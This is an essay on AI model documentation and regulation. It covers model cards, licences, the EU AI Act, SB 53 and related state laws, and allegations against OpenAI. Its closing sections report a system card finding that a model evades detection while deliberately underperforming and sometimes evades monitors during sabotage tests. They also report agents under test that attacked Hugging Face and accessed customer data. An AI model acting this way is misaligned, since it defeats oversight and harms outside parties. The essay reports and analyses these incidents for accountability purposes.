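Governments and large companies can afford to write such records, but a charity may worry that it can't. Yang and colleagues list commercial tools for managing AI compliance at prices from $799 a month to $170,000 a year. However, 12 practitioners took an average of 28 minutes to fill in the researchers' own detailed card. Testing takes longer, but a charity can still run a small test. If a housing adviser needs three minutes to mark one reply, marking 200 replies to real tenants' questions takes ten hours. The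 charity can't work out for itself what the other two organisations did, so it depends on them to write it down. EU rules will make some builders ask for this information. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions for makers of hiring systems, including which outside models they used, which versions, and how they changed them.

### What a card can't do

Better cards would help the charity understand the model, but Chae and colleagues argue that cards alone can't govern what happens to open-weight models after release. A card can inform people. It can't forbid anything, and it can't settle whether the developer, the firm or the charity answers for a harm. They therefore want three layers that agree with each other:

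- The card gives information, such as "the model often gets notice periods wrong".
- The acceptable use policy sets rules, such as "do not use the model for legal advice without professional review".
- The licence gives the rules legal force, for example by letting the developer withdraw permission from anyone who breaks them.

Most popular models lack the middle layer. Of the 500 that Chae and colleagues surveyed, 85.0 per cent had an explicit licence, but only 21.2 per cent had an acceptable use policy. They did not count Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models, which make up 19.2 per cent of the sample, because neither the cards nor the licences refer to it. Including it would raise the share to about 40 per cent. Leaving it out seems right for this purpose, since a charity that reads the card and the licence would not learn that the policy exists.

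The policies also differ. DeepSeek's restrictions cover military use, for instance, while those for the image generator Stable Diffusion cover medical and legal uses. A firm that combines several models may have to follow several sets of restrictions.

Chae and colleagues are right that a card can't allocate responsibility, but the licence they propose allocates it rather one-sidedly. They adapt Apache 2.0, the most common licence in their sample. Like the original, their version offers no warranty, excludes nearly all of the developer's liability for damages, and makes the user solely responsible for deciding whether a use is appropriate. It adds a warning that the model may generate false statements. Under these terms the charity would carry almost all the risk, including for faults that only the developer could have found. The tenant who received the wrong notice period never agreed to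 the licence, so it does little to settle who is accountable to her.

### Models that shape other models

A model can also inherit behaviour from models that don't appear in its list of components. Many developers train on synthetic data, meaning text written by another model. Some train a smaller model to imitate a larger one's replies (distillation), or use another model to score replies during training. The new model may then pick up the other model's errors, style of refusing and standards for what is acceptable without copying any of its parameters. Chae and colleagues call this "hidden heritage" and complain that developers rarely disclose it in any standard way.

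Suppose the software firm had a commercial chatbot write the 40,000 answers about renting. If that chatbot had confused English and Scottish tenancy law, the charity's chatbot might repeat the mistake, and the charity would have no reason to suspect it. Comparing the two chatbots' answers wouldn't reliably expose the error, because they would probably agree.

The safety card that Chae and colleagues propose would require developers to name each model that influenced theirs, along with its provider. They would also state how it influenced their model, whether it affected abilities, style or safety behaviour, and roughly what share of the training data came from it. Developers who used another model's scores in training would say whether people had checked those scores. They could tick "unknown" or list what they can't establish, for example because the other model is proprietary.

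The card ends with a notice to anyone who modifies the model. According to the notice, the card's safety results apply only to that release, and a firm that fine-tunes the model should test it again and mark which of the old statements are still valid instead of simply copying the original card. If the software firm had followed this notice, the charity would have received most of the table above ready-made.

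The proposal's priorities are questionable. Chae and colleagues strongly recommend disclosing a model's origins but make numerical safety benchmarks optional, because they think safety results are hard to interpret without knowing what shaped the model. Knowing the origins helps a deployer decide what to test, but it doesn't show how often the model fails. Much of the section on safety behaviour is also a checklist, with items such as whether the model avoids specific legal advice without disclaimers. Unless the developer adds a figure, a ticked box could mean that the model does so in 60 per cent of cases or in 99.

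### Permissive licences and use restrictions

Permissive licences let anyone use, change and redistribute a model for almost any purpose, and 61.4 per cent of the 500 models had one. Apache 2.0 covered 223 of them. It lists every condition for redistributing the work, and none restricts what people use it for. If a developer releases a model under Apache 2.0 and also publishes a policy against unsupervised legal advice, the charity has two contradictory documents. Chae and colleagues think the licence often overrides the policy. US courts have also been reluctant to enforce terms that people could reach only through a link and never clearly agreed to.

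Their revised licence attaches the policy, borrowed from Meta's Llama 4, and lets the developer end the licence after a serious breach. It also requires anyone who distributes a modified model to state in an accompanying card that they changed it. Anyone who uses the model's output to train and distribute another model must begin the new model's name with the original's, which would make some of the original's hidden influence visible.

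A developer can't monitor downloaded copies of its model. The charity's chatbot, for example, may run on the charity's own server. Chae and colleagues accept this and suggest other forms of pressure: making people acknowledge the safety information before downloading, letting users report violations, giving well-documented models more visibility, and having hosting sites remove models linked to repeated misuse. These could influence the software firm, which distributes its version through such a site. They would have little effect on the charity, and removing a model from the site does not delete existing copies.

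Removal by a platform has its own risks, because licence terms can give the platform grounds for removing political mockery as well as dangerous tools. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed two models relating to China's leader, Xi Jinping, one with a name referring to Winnie-the-Pooh. The site cited the licence of the underlying project in its published reasons for a removal. It first blacked out parts of the record of the request, then revealed more after journalists reported on the research.

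Evidence also suggests that downstream projects seldom keep a model's licence restrictions. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed licences from models on Hugging Face into about 140,000 software projects. In 35.5 per cent of the steps from model to application, the project dropped restrictive terms and used a permissive licence. Licences written for machine learning, with limits on use, stayed in the same category in only 0.4 per cent of cases, compared with 91.9 per cent for permissive licences.

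Some of these cases may not be breaches. A project that only downloads a model when it runs might not be redistributing it, and Jewitt and colleagues acknowledge that even lawyers find compatibility hard to judge. Their software could find a valid licence for 86.4 per cent of the conflicts in applications, so most project owners had probably been careless or confused rather than faced with an impossible choice. Still, if a developer doesn't pass on a restriction, it can't guide whoever later deploys the system.

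The objection from open-source principles is harder to answer. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, does not allow licences to restrict fields of use, so the revised Apache licence would not qualify as open source. Chae and colleagues reply that clear rules reduce uncertainty for researchers. That may be true of a ban on building weapons, but "high-risk use" or "legal advice" can be hard to define, and a cautious charity without a lawyer might give up a useful service that the developer did not mean to forbid.

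Permissive release also has benefits for accountability. The charity can keep the exact version it tested, so no supplier can change or withdraw it without notice, as happened to the models in Facchini's experiment. Outside researchers can study the network itself without asking permission or worrying that the developer will cancel their licence. Sidhpurwala and colleagues argue from the history of open-source software that public scrutiny helps people find and fix faults faster, although a fix to an open-weight model doesn't reach copies that people have already downloaded. Licence restrictions also bind mainly those who intend to obey them, so they would worry the charity without stopping someone who wants to defraud tenants.

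Use policies also raise a question of legitimacy, because a private company decides alone what everybody else may do. Chae and colleagues cite earlier work holding that such rules are defensible only if they are clear, predictable and proportionate, and if society broadly agrees that the forbidden conduct is wrong. A ban on generating images of child abuse easily meets that test, but a ban on unsupervised legal advice might not, since many tenants can't afford a lawyer and would be left with no advice.

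The revised licence combines documentation requirements with limits on use, but developers could separate the two. Apache 2.0 already requires people to mark the files they change and to pass on certain notices. Extending this to model cards would oblige the software firm to record its changes and keep the developer's notices, without limiting what the charity may do with the model. A developer could also forbid a few uses where the potential harm is severe and few people would object to a ban. Enforcement would still be uncertain, partly because these licences rest on copyright and no court has settled whether copyright protects a model's parameters. But a firm that wants to comply can easily add a page about its changes, which the charity needs more than a list of prohibitions.

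## What documentation do laws require?

A licence binds only people who accept it, and the developer chooses its terms. A legislature can impose duties on developers without their agreement. The European Union passed a general AI law in 2024, and California passed one for the most powerful models in 2025. New York and Illinois now have laws much like California's. Europe's law covers many more models and products, but it reserves most of the required documents for regulators and business customers. The American laws make developers publish a report, though it may contain nothing about everyday errors.

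### Three readers under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems built on them. The rules for models cover "general-purpose" models, which can perform many tasks and serve as the basis of many products. Under guidelines the European Commission, the EU's executive, issued in July 2025, a model usually qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, images or video. Article 53 requires the developer to adopt a copyright policy and to write documents for three kinds of reader.

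| Reader | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|
| The Commission's AI Office and national authorities, when they ask | The technical documentation in Annex XI: the model's tasks, design, size, licence and acceptable use policy; how the developer trained it and why; the origin, amount and selection of the data, with checks for bias; computing power and energy; evaluation results |
| Companies that build the model into their products | The information in Annex XII: the model's tasks, design, size, licence and acceptable use policy; how to connect it to other software; the longest input it accepts; the type and origin of its data |
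| The public | A summary of the content used for training |

A developer can comply with Article 53 of the EU AI Act without publishing a model card. It has to share its evaluation results, which are central to the format Mitchell and colleagues proposed, only with regulators and only if they ask.

Companies that build on the model may also get too little information to judge it. Article 53 entitles them to documentation that gives them a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations, but the minimum list in Annex XII doesn't include test results. A developer could therefore argue that a sentence about "possible inaccuracies" is enough, while a customer could argue that the law requires error rates.

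The charity with the housing chatbot might get almost no documentation, because of two exceptions. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and makes its parameters and design public, doesn't have to write the documents for regulators or other companies unless the model poses a systemic risk. The software firm that trained the model further on 40,000 questions would probably be exempt too, because under the Commission's guidelines a firm that modifies a model takes on Article 53's duties only if its extra training used more than about a third of the original computing power. The charity could still read a summary of the original training content, but the Act would not require the firm to document its own examples.

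The public summary fills a gap, since companies in the 2025 Transparency Index disclosed less about training data than about any other subject. The Commission wrote a compulsory template for it. *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), says the summary lists the main data collections and explains the other sources, partly to help copyright holders exercise their rights. Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* adds that developers who keep training a model after release must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is material. Under the template, large companies that collect text from the web name the top 10 per cent of internet domains by amount of content. An author could learn from this that a company had collected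 text from a particular site, but not whether it had used her books.

### The Code of Practice and systemic risk

Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in the EU, writes that developers who don't sign have to comply with the three chapters in some other way (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In 2025 Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

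The Code's transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which combines the two annexes and shows who is entitled to see each entry. Companies that sign the Code agree to keep every version of the completed form for ten years after the model goes on the market. They normally have 14 days to answer a product maker's request for further information. The Code encourages them to consider publishing parts of the form, but doesn't require it.

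Developers of models with systemic risk, meaning the potential for very large-scale harm, have extra duties. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Article 55 requires developers of all these models to evaluate them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, to assess and reduce the risks, to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and to protect the models against theft and attack. Annex XI also requires a detailed account of how the developer tested the model and what the tests found.

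Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter write a general framework for managing risk and a separate Model Report for each model. The Model Report explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what conditions that judgement would no longer hold. It also contains random samples of test inputs and the model's outputs. This information would have filled some of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found in developers' public reports.

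Companies should send the AI Office the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, although a company acting in good faith can send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 working days later. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the company can't find qualified ones or the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed. Companies have to publish a summary only if, and to the extent that, it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The public may therefore see much less than the AI Office does, even for the most powerful models.

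### High-risk systems

The Act's rules for high-risk systems come closer to documenting what a deployer does with a model, which a document about the model can't describe. They cover products such as those that rank job applicants, mark students' work or assess a person's credit. The maker must write technical documentation before selling the product and keep it for ten years. The product must record events automatically, and the maker and deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

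The maker must also give deployers instructions for use. These cover the product's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could create risks and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. The instructions are closer to the 2018 model card than anything in Article 53 is. The Act also goes beyond model cards by requiring employers to tell job applicants when they use a high-risk system to help make hiring decisions. Applicants can ask for an explanation of the system's role if the decision significantly affects them.

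Companies don't have to do any of this yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending law passed in 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that form part of regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. These rules contain most of the Act's documentation requirements for systems in use. Even when they apply, an airline's customer-service chatbot will probably not count as high-risk. Since August 2026 such a chatbot has had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, but this disclosure would not have corrected what Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt about fares.

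### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's law-firm briefing *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office can now demand information and documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit would be €300 million. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also fine a company just for refusing an information request.

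Another regulation, included in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), has been in force since 10 August. It governs how developers must give evaluators technical access to a model, how the Commission chooses independent experts, and how a company can respond before being fined. The AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model without an invitation from the developer, which METR needed at OpenAI.

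The AI Office first used these powers in late August, when it sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The best-supported date is 24 August, given by Mätzler. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes a Commission statement of 1 September, but that was a later announcement. A Commission spokesman had already confirmed the requests by 26 August, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

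The questions were mostly about safety and copyright, and developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55. A request is a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation. The Commission didn't name the companies, and the requests and replies don't automatically become public.

It took a tougher tone in September, after AI agents had attacked other organisations' computers. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. By mid-October, the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews. Constantin (2026) notes in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One obvious reason for doubt is that the Act generally exempts research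 and testing that a company does before releasing a model.

The AI Office may also lack the staff to use its powers fully. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which Pour Demain, a policy organisation, judged the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. However, the office can learn about problems through the separate channels it has opened for complaints from the public, for whistleblowers at AI companies, and for product makers that suspect a breach by the developer of a model they use. The channel for product makers could help a company whose supplier refuses to provide the information in Annex XII.

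### What California's SB 53 requires

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers far fewer models. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general model with more than 10^26 computing operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

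Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. The statute directs California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it releases a new model or a substantially modified one. The report must contain:

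- the developer's website and a way for people to contact it
- the release date
- the languages the model supports and the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses, and any general restrictions or conditions on use.

A developer can put this information in a system card or model card instead of a separate document, which gives model cards a small role in law. The basic requirements could be met in half a page, and "general assistance" might be enough for the entry on intended uses. SB 53 doesn't require error rates, results for different groups of people or a description of the test data, so a document could satisfy the statute while leaving out most of what the 2018 format asked for.

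Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and other steps taken to follow their own safety framework. They don't have to use outside evaluators, and if none took part, they can lawfully say so. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. This definition would not cover a system that gave thousands of people slightly wrong medical advice.

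The safety framework is a separate public document in which a large developer describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. It covers the thresholds at which the company considers a capability dangerous and how the company uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased models and responds to incidents. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. It must also follow the framework, so breaking a commitment in it can violate the law.

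Developers may remove material from these documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must tell the public what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. For large frontier developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their framework. Statements are exempt if the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. The ban doesn't cover an exaggerated claim about how accurately a model answers legal questions, although a general consumer protection law might.

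SB 53 sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only for large frontier developers, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. A smaller company that trained a frontier model would still have to publish the transparency report, but the law sets no fine for failing to publish it.

Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from public records requests. The definition of an incident is narrow. For instance, losing control of a model does not by itself count unless it kills or injures someone. Employees who work on these risks may report serious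 dangers and violations to the authorities, and the company may not punish them for it.

### California's training-data law

California has a separate law on training data, AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of generative AI offered to the public in California and has no threshold for computing power or revenue. Developers must post a high-level summary of their training data, including the sources or owners of the datasets, roughly how many data points they contain, and when the developer collected them. The summary also covers whether the datasets included copyrighted material or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

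Under AB 2013, a developer includes anyone who substantially modifies a generative system for public use, for example by fine-tuning it. If the software firm behind the housing chatbot offered its version to Californians, it would probably have to describe its 40,000 questions and answers, which the EU's rules on models would not require. It would also have to disclose whether it had used synthetic data, though not necessarily which model generated the data. But the required "high-level summary" can be very general, and AB 2013 contains no penalty of its own, so enforcement would probably depend on California's broader law against unfair business practices.

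### New York and Illinois

The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have required large developers to hire outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but legislators removed that requirement. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same thresholds as SB 53, requires the same contents in the transparency report, and also lets developers put them in a system card or model card.

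The remaining differences mostly favour the regulator. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must share the costs of a new office in the Department of Financial Services and file a statement with it naming their main owners and contacts for officials. The framework must describe the company's methods "in detail", a phrase that SB 53 does not contain. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

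The new office can also write further rules, including rules on what companies must publish, so New York could require more informative reports without passing another law. California's legislators rejected a similar power. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an earlier draft let the Attorney General revise the key definitions, but under the final law, a department only recommends changes.

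Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires large developers to have an independent audit every year. Dougherty (2026), of Capitol News Illinois, describes this as the first such requirement in the country. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

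Under a version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before its final passage, neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee couldn't depend on the result. The auditor could see the full versions of published documents and any other material it reasonably needed, but the developer could insist that the auditor read them on the premises and take no copies. The developer then had 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. That version also required the risk summaries to be in a format that software can read, which would make reports from different companies easier to compare.

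The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. This could catch a company that promised a test and skipped it, or described the results misleadingly. It would not necessarily catch a company whose framework was too weak, because the audit doesn't apply a separate standard of safety. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, so the usual conflict of interest remains.

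### Could federal law override the states?

Congress can override state laws but has not yet passed a general law that does so. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI legislation but dropped it. That December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law to replace state rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces this history and notes that a further order in June created only a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models.

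Executive orders don't repeal state statutes, and Congress had stalled by June (Levy, 2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*). On 26 October, Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* reported that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law. Companies therefore have to plan for the state laws, although a later federal statute could replace them.

| Law | Who must comply | Documents | Readers | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
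|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers that offer them in the EU, with exceptions for open models | Technical documentation, information for product makers, training summary | Regulators, product makers, the public | AI Office can demand documents and test models | €15m or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, or that the Commission designates | The same, plus risk evaluations and incident reports | Mostly the AI Office | The same; the Code adds outside evaluators | The same |
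| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Makers and deployers | Technical documentation, logs, instructions | Regulators, deployers | National authorities; makers assess many products themselves | The same |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500m in revenue | Transparency report; safety framework for large developers | The public; some reports only for the state | None required | $1m per violation, for large developers only |
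| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | Training-data summary | The public | None required | None of its own |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As SB 53 | As SB 53, plus an ownership and contact statement | The public; some reports only for the state | None required | $1m, then $3m for each later violation |
| Illinois Safety Measures Act (from January 2027) | As SB 53 | As SB 53, plus an audit report | The public; some reports only for the state | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | $1m, then $3m for later violations |

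### Disclosure or conduct?

The American laws largely make companies describe their conduct without requiring it to be safe, which is a common complaint about all of these laws. SB 53 sets no test that a model must pass, and each company decides which capabilities are too dangerous and what to do about them. The complaint applies much less to the AI Act, because Article 55 requires developers to reduce systemic risks and secure their models regardless of what they have promised. The Act also bans some uses of AI outright.

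SB 53 regulates conduct indirectly by requiring companies to follow their published frameworks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes this as an attempt to turn voluntary commitments into public accountability. But the obligation also gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one company writes that outside experts will test every new model for two weeks, and another writes that it "may consult experts where appropriate". If neither arranges any tests, only the first has clearly broken the law. New York's requirement for detail should make the second company's sentence harder to defend, and the state's regulator could write rules against such vagueness.

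Defenders of the Californian approach call it "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) give the fullest defence in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. AI changes so fast, they argue, that legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 eases this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. It relies on companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, also considers mandatory transparency the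 right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

The argument for starting with disclosure is fairly persuasive for catastrophic risks, because researchers still disagree about how to test for them and a test written into law in 2025 might already be useless. The argument is less persuasive for ordinary errors and unfairness. Developers already know how to count false answers or compare results across groups, but SB 53 doesn't require those figures, so it will produce little evidence for a later law on these problems. Politics explains part of the omission. Levy reports that governors vetoed or otherwise derailed earlier state bills, including efforts to hold developers accountable for bias, because they considered the bills too burdensome for the industry.

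Verification is the weaker part of SB 53's approach. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The statute mostly supports this objection. California receives summaries and incident reports, but SB 53 gives no agency a routine right to inspect a company's test results or run its models. The Attorney General could obtain internal documents in a lawsuit, but would first need some reason to sue. Singer and colleagues themselves write that California needs to strengthen its ability to carry out evaluations and make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

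Illinois's audits and the AI Office's powers come closer to verification. The Illinois audit will happen every year and produce a public report, but it mainly checks whether the company kept its own promises. The AI Office can test a model directly and enforce duties that the company did not write, but it chooses when to act, may be short of staff, and keeps much of what it learns confidential. A law that combined the AI Office's access to models with Illinois's regular public reports would serve outside readers better than either does.

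The size of the fines also affects how seriously companies take these duties. Under SB 53, a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. Such a company could pay the fine more easily than it could delay a major release, although repeated violations, bad publicity and evidence for other lawsuits would add to the harm. The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover is much harder to ignore.

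None of the three state laws on frontier models is designed to compensate people harmed by a language system. Only attorneys general can collect the fines. New York's law expressly creates no private right to sue, and it preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for a catastrophe, so the problem of many hands remains. California and New York leave people's rights under other laws intact, but someone in Moffatt's position would still have to bring an ordinary claim, such as negligent misrepresentation, and could use a published card as evidence if it covered the error.

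## What happens when a company's conduct departs from its documents?

A published framework or card records what a company promised or knew. Someone else has to decide whether the company broke its promise, and what it should do or pay if it did. In 2026 a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53, and ten American states sued OpenAI over its safety practices or its statements about them. OpenAI disputes the accusations, and no court appears to have ruled on any of them.

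### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times that year. The allegation concerns the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May as the safety framework that SB 53 requires. The framework covers four kinds of severe risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI rates how dangerous a model's capabilities are in tiers from 1 to 3.

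OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026) that none of their system cards contains a tier or section matching any of the four categories. The Midas Project argues that OpenAI therefore broke SB 53's rule that companies must follow their own frameworks.

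OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements. The Astra card rates the model under the Preparedness Framework, but according to the Midas Project, that framework contains no assessment of loss of control.

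| Risk | Frontier Governance Framework | GPT-6 Astra system card |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three tiers. A Tier 3 model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | No tier, but a "Critical" rating under the Preparedness Framework, in very similar words |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three tiers, mostly about biological and chemical threats | No tier; the tests include attempts to get round refusals on biological subjects |
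| Harmful manipulation | No tiers yet; OpenAI calls its approach exploratory | No tier |
| Loss of control | Three tiers, which OpenAI calls exploratory except on self-improvement | No tier, but many tests of alignment and of how well monitors detect misbehaviour |

The allegation is weakest on manipulation, because OpenAI had not defined any tiers to assign. On cyberattacks, readers can infer from the "Critical" rating that Astra probably belongs in Tier 3, so they lose little information without the label.

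The omission matters more for loss of control. A Tier 2 model can "reliably evade detection", including by people or software reading its chain of thought. In the card, OpenAI reports that Astra can escape detection when it deliberately underperforms on tests, and can sometimes evade monitors when testers ask it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI is in the best position to judge whether that counts as "reliably". Without a tier, readers have the test results but don't know what OpenAI concluded from them.

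However, OpenAI promises less in its framework than the allegation suggests. It says that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", but never says outright that it will publish a model's tier. It puts the results of its assessments in a Model Report and publishes details in system cards "or in other reporting", so it could have assigned tiers without printing them in the cards. Forlini reports that OpenAI committed to different precautions for each tier, but the framework contains no such list. OpenAI says only that it tailors its precautions to a model's capability and deployment, so even a published tier would not show exactly what OpenAI had to do.

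OpenAI's framework treats the Model Report as the transparency report that SB 53 requires developers to publish. If the system card serves as that report, it should summarise OpenAI's assessment of loss of control. If there is a separate report, OpenAI should have published it when it released the model. OpenAI might reply that the card's pages on alignment and monitoring are the summary, since SB 53 doesn't require tiers. That is a reasonable argument, but readers can't tell from the results alone whether OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable, or why. The Midas Project has identified a gap in the cards, though it is uncertain whether the gap breaks the law.

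The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports a simpler accusation from the Midas Project, that SpaceXAI may have broken California law by failing to publish transparency reports. A court could settle that mostly by checking whether the reports exist. In OpenAI's case, it would have to interpret the framework's wording and decide how much a summary must contain.

The Midas Project can't bring either case itself, because only California's Attorney General can sue under SB 53. If a court counted each of OpenAI's three releases as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, does not appear to have announced any action over the missing tiers. His office announced an investigation into OpenAI in September and sued the company in November, but the suit centres on a July attack by OpenAI's agents.

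### An incident below the reporting threshold

About 700 agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI had clearly lost control of its models, yet California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

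A loss of control counts under SB 53 only if it kills or injures someone, and the July attack exposed data rather than causing death or injury. This is a poor test for what should be reported to a regulator, because the same containment failure could let an agent reach a collection of datasets or a hospital's computers, and which one it reaches may be partly luck. A regulator that hears only about deaths and injuries can't learn from the failures that came before them.

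Under a reporting duty, the public might not have learned much more about this attack, because OpenAI announced it on 21 July and the California Legislature exempted incident reports from public records requests. The duty would have mattered more for incidents that OpenAI did not announce. Bonta alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but admitted to his office that there had been more than 80. If both figures count the same kind of event, the public knew of at most a third of them. California obtained the higher figure through an investigation, but a broader duty would have required OpenAI to report these incidents as they happened.

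With a very low reporting threshold, officials could receive more reports than they can read. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) refers to reports that AI companies were investigating thousands of autonomous attacks and similar events. The law could require prompt reports when a model gains access to someone else's computers, and a periodic summary of escapes that stayed inside the company. Large developers already send California regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, so the periodic summary would not need a new channel.

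State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, blames the gap on Governor Newsom's veto of his earlier and broader bill, SB 1047. OpenAI also called for a stronger law in August, saying that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wanted rules that go beyond reporting (Fortune, 2026).

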